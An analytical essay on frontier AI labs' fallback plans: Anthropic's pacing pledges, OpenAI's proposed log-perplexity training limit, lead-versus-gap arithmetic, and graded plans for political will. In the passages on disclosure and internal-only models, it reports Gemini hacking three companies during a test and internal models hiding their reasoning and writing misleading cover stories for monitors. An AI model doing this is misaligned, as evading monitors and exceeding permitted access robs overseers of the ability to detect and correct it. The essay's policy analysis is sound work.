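Amodei also wants a law that blocks the training or deployment of models that cross capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. This resembles the rule Anthropic dropped in February. A law would stop competitors from ignoring the rule, but the thresholds would be just as ambiguous. Lifland supports giving the government power to block models, but he expects disputed judgments to be unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is so immature. He would rather cap the computing power companies may use for AI research, which is easier to measure.

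Amodei puts the essay's most far-reaching fallback in parentheses. He believes that AI can be built safely, and writes that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Mowshowitz replies that Amodei explains neither why he believes this nor how he would find out if he was wrong. If interpretability fails without anyone noticing, the company could lose the evidence that would make it stop.

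### OpenAI's proposed limit

OpenAI also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September 2026, after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model over concerns*. It released GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks later. The newer model may be safer as a result, but the halt only briefly interrupted OpenAI's release of more capable models.

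In November, Pachocki proposed something closer to a real trigger. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he argued for tracking progress by log-perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token in text it has not seen. If the model gives the correct tokens probabilities p₁, p₂, … p_N, then

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ log p_i

Lower scores are better. With natural logarithms, a score of 0.99 means the model gives the correct token a probability of about 37% on average (geometric mean), and 0.69 means about 50%.

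| Log-perplexity | What OpenAI observed or expects |
|---|---|
| About 0.99 | GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | GPT-4 could reason usefully in a chain of thought |
| Below 0.8 | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 | Further transformative abilities, of unknown kinds |

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a score, perhaps combined with other measurements, that none of them will go beyond until they can understand and monitor AI well enough. His example of a sufficient milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors. OpenAI's plan currently sets no consequence if its primary bet fails. Under such a limit, models could not advance past the agreed point until something had replaced the failing monitor.

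He has not yet named a first limit, and an agreement would need a fair way to compare models. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models divide text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose one model splits a 1,000-word text into 1,300 tokens with an average error of 0.70 per token, while another splits it into 2,000 tokens with an average error of 0.50. The first predicts the text better, with a total error of 910 against 1,000, even though the second looks far more advanced when measured per token. Measuring the error per word or per character would remove this distortion.

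Perplexity also describes a model before developers draw out its abilities with further training, so two models with equal scores could differ a good deal in what they can do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers it a good candidate for one measure among several. Mowshowitz also quotes a METR employee who thinks it is a much better basis for pacing than computing power alone, because much of the recent acceleration appears to come from using computing power more efficiently.

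The labs may have little time to agree on common safety limits. Pachocki thinks AI-driven research could produce many rapid advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs*. He also expects AI to help with alignment and monitoring, but probably not fast enough to keep up with those advances.

Google DeepMind adopted a framework broadly similar to Anthropic's within a few months of the first Responsible Scaling Policy. It could delay a model to gain time for the protections in its 2025 plan. But Semafor reported that its chief executive, like Amodei, has suggested that no company can slow down alone without regulators' involvement. If that is the company's settled view, its fallback depends largely on governments.

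Rules triggered by incidents would also need prompt disclosure. KTVU's timeline records that Google's Gemini hacked into three companies during a test in May 2026 and that Google disclosed it in September after an inquiry from The Wall Street Journal. A regulator relying on public reports would have learned of the incident four months after it happened.

### Should the strongest models stay inside the labs?

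*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports, based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be safely released. The sources described models that were far more powerful than the public ones and difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some of these models hid their reasoning entirely or wrote misleading "cover stories" for the monitors.

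Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Staff are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use, perhaps while selling products that give customers limited access to what the models can do. Several employees told Mills that executives no longer understood how serious the risks were. People with direct knowledge of the models feared that executives would put profit first.

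An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company may slow down or hold back even when this is costly.

The sources are anonymous and Mills does not estimate what share of employees agree with them, so the report is better evidence of a serious internal dispute than of majority opinion. The sources' description of the models fits what the companies have published about models recognizing when they are being tested and reasoning in less readable ways.

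Anthropic identifies the main weakness of internal-only use in its reply. Withholding a model from the public prevents customers from misusing it, but the model may have its most dangerous opportunities inside the lab, where it can reach research code and the next training run. Withholding models while using them freely in research could also widen the gap between what a lab has and what outsiders can examine. Internal-only use could be a fallback for failed alignment research only if the lab also limited its own use, and 14 days is a modest start.

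### The gap and the buffer

A plan that depends on waiting works only if developers can wait long enough for a method that can make powerful AI safe or show that it is safe. The gap is the time between the arrival of powerful AI and the arrival of that method. The buffer is how long developers can wait without losing control over when powerful AI appears, and it must be at least as long as the gap.

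Amodei's April 2025 estimates put reliable interpretability three to nine years after powerful AI. He hoped that export controls on chips would give democratic countries a one- or two-year lead over China, and that they could use some of that time for interpretability.

By November 2026, his estimate of the available lead had shrunk. He wrote that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese developers. The table shows how many more years the method would take after the buffer ran out.

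| Powerful AI | Reliable interpretability | Gap | Two-year buffer | One-year buffer | Six-month buffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 2027, as in Anthropic's goal | Under 1 year | None | None | Up to 0.5 years |
| 2027 | 2030 | 3 years | 1 year | 2 years | 2.5 years |
| 2026 | 2035 | 9 years | 7 years | 8 years | 8.5 years |

The plan works only in the first row, and even there a six-month buffer might fall slightly short. Amodei's plan would therefore have fit his dates if the 2027 goal was met and detecting most problems was enough. If his longer forecast was right, developers who used their whole lead would still be without the method for at least a year.

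If Anthropic stops alone, it has less time to work with than a country would, because its buffer is only its lead over the nearest rival company, which may be in the same country. CA23 (2026) argues in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* that Anthropic in effect plans to race to the most capable AI it can control and then use its lead to work on alignment, but will probably have less than a month of lead left by then.

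Faster progress also shortens a lead. If a rival is six months behind and both companies start moving twice as fast, the rival will reach the leader's present position in three months. The lead could therefore shrink just as AI starts to accelerate research.

Developers could close the gap by speeding up interpretability research or by relying on it less. To finish three years of remaining research within a one-year buffer, they would have to work three times as fast without making powerful AI arrive sooner. Automated researchers might make that pace possible, but they also speed up capability research. Alternatively, a lab could use a method that is ready sooner, or keep its models easy enough to monitor that it needs less from interpretability.

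Slowing capability research in one country does not lengthen the buffer. A US waiting period that delays powerful AI by five months uses up five months of the US lead over China. That may be a good use of the lead, but the buffer can't be longer than the lead unless China slows down as well.

For this reason, Lifland thinks that making the risk very small probably requires an international agreement. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the US is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a shared slowdown. If China were determined to race anyway, he would resume the work, but as slowly as the US could without losing.

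Amodei also lists coordination with authoritarian governments as the last of his three steps, after embedded evaluators and coordination among democracies. He considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, and the pacing he proposes would allow training to continue. He and Lifland therefore disagree more about how much time an agreement must provide than about whether one would help.

### Plans for different amounts of political will

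A lab cannot know in advance how much help governments will give. In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, who had criticised Bowman's checklist, suggested preparing a different plan for each level of political and company will.

| Plan | Who is willing to act | Time available for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments reach a strong international agreement | About ten years |
| B | The US government makes protecting the US lead a top priority | One to three years |
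| C | The leading company will spend much of its own lead | Months |
| D | A small group of worried employees, with limited support from the company | Little or no delay |
| E | Almost nobody with influence inside the company | None |

Greenblatt put the risk of AI taking over at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. These are personal estimates, but they imply that people's willingness to act could change the risk about tenfold. The estimated risk is still considerable under Plan A, even with a decade of international cooperation, because more time does not guarantee that the research will succeed.

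Labs should prepare differently for each level of will. With ten years, developers can pursue agendas with long sequential steps, including new theory. They can do little more in a few months than apply nearly finished methods, so a lab expecting Plan C should put more effort into making several existing checks usable. The small group in Plan D has to choose measures undemanding enough for an indifferent company to accept, such as basic monitoring of internal agents.

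Amodei's three steps could move the world up this list, since coordination among democracies might lead to something like Plan B, and coordination with China might lead to something like Plan A. Anthropic's recent delays look like a limited version of Plan C. A lab whose safety argument works only under Plan A has no fallback in the years before an agreement, and perhaps none at all if negotiations fail.

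### Does it help if only one lab stops?

People who agree that AI is very dangerous still disagree about whether one careful lab should stop by itself. The writer Scott Alexander supports a worldwide pause but argues against telling companies and countries to stop regardless of what others do. According to Mowshowitz's *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander thinks a worldwide pause probably won't happen, so many of the good outcomes will come from worlds where the race continues. In those worlds, it helps to have companies at the frontier that care about alignment. If only those companies stop, and their most worried employees resign, only the less careful developers will remain.

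Mowshowitz answers that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs an extremely good reason to continue, and that resignations accompanied by public warnings have plainly had an effect. He accepts that the practical difference between them is smaller than it first seems. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the race to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog, where slowing down is no substitute for stopping. He considers it optimistic to assume six further generations of Claude once AI starts rapidly improving itself. Even on that assumption, waiting 14 days for each generation would add only 84 days.

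The disagreement depends largely on two quantities: how much more dangerous the rival is, and how likely one lab's decision is to slow everyone down. Suppose a careful lab is about to build a dangerous model first, with a 20% chance of catastrophe. If it stops for good, a rival builds the model with a 40% chance of catastrophe, unless the decision leads to a general slowdown that cuts the chance to 10%. If q is the probability of that slowdown, the risk after stopping is

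0.4 × (1 − q) + 0.1 × q

Stopping reduces the risk only if q is above two-thirds. If the rival's chance of catastrophe is 25%, q only has to be above one-third. If the rival is no more dangerous than the careful lab, any chance of a slowdown is enough. A lab that thinks itself much safer than its competitors will therefore tend to conclude that it should continue, and it has an obvious interest in thinking so.

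A delay shorter than the lab's lead avoids most of this problem. If a lab is four months ahead and uses three of those months to cut its own risk from 20% to 15%, it still builds the model first and the overall risk falls. The usual objection to unilateral action, that a worse developer will take over, does not apply to a delay this short, though it may apply to one of three years.

The record partly supports both sides. Anthropic held back Claude in 2022, and this did not prevent a race. But other companies copied its safety framework and its promise of embedded evaluators, so one lab's example can change what rivals do. These steps demand much less of a lab than stopping would, and rivals may be slower to copy a more demanding one.

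A conditional promise could make stopping less risky for a lab. Each lab would agree to stop at a defined point if the others did, so none would lose its position by signing. Tech Trenches dismissed an earlier pledge of this kind from Anthropic, arguing that Anthropic would never have to keep it because at least one rival would always refuse. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support. By 15 January 2027, Anthropic plans to publish a proposal for how policymakers could target the pace of AI development, or explain why it decided not to. Its postponed training run is due to begin the same month.
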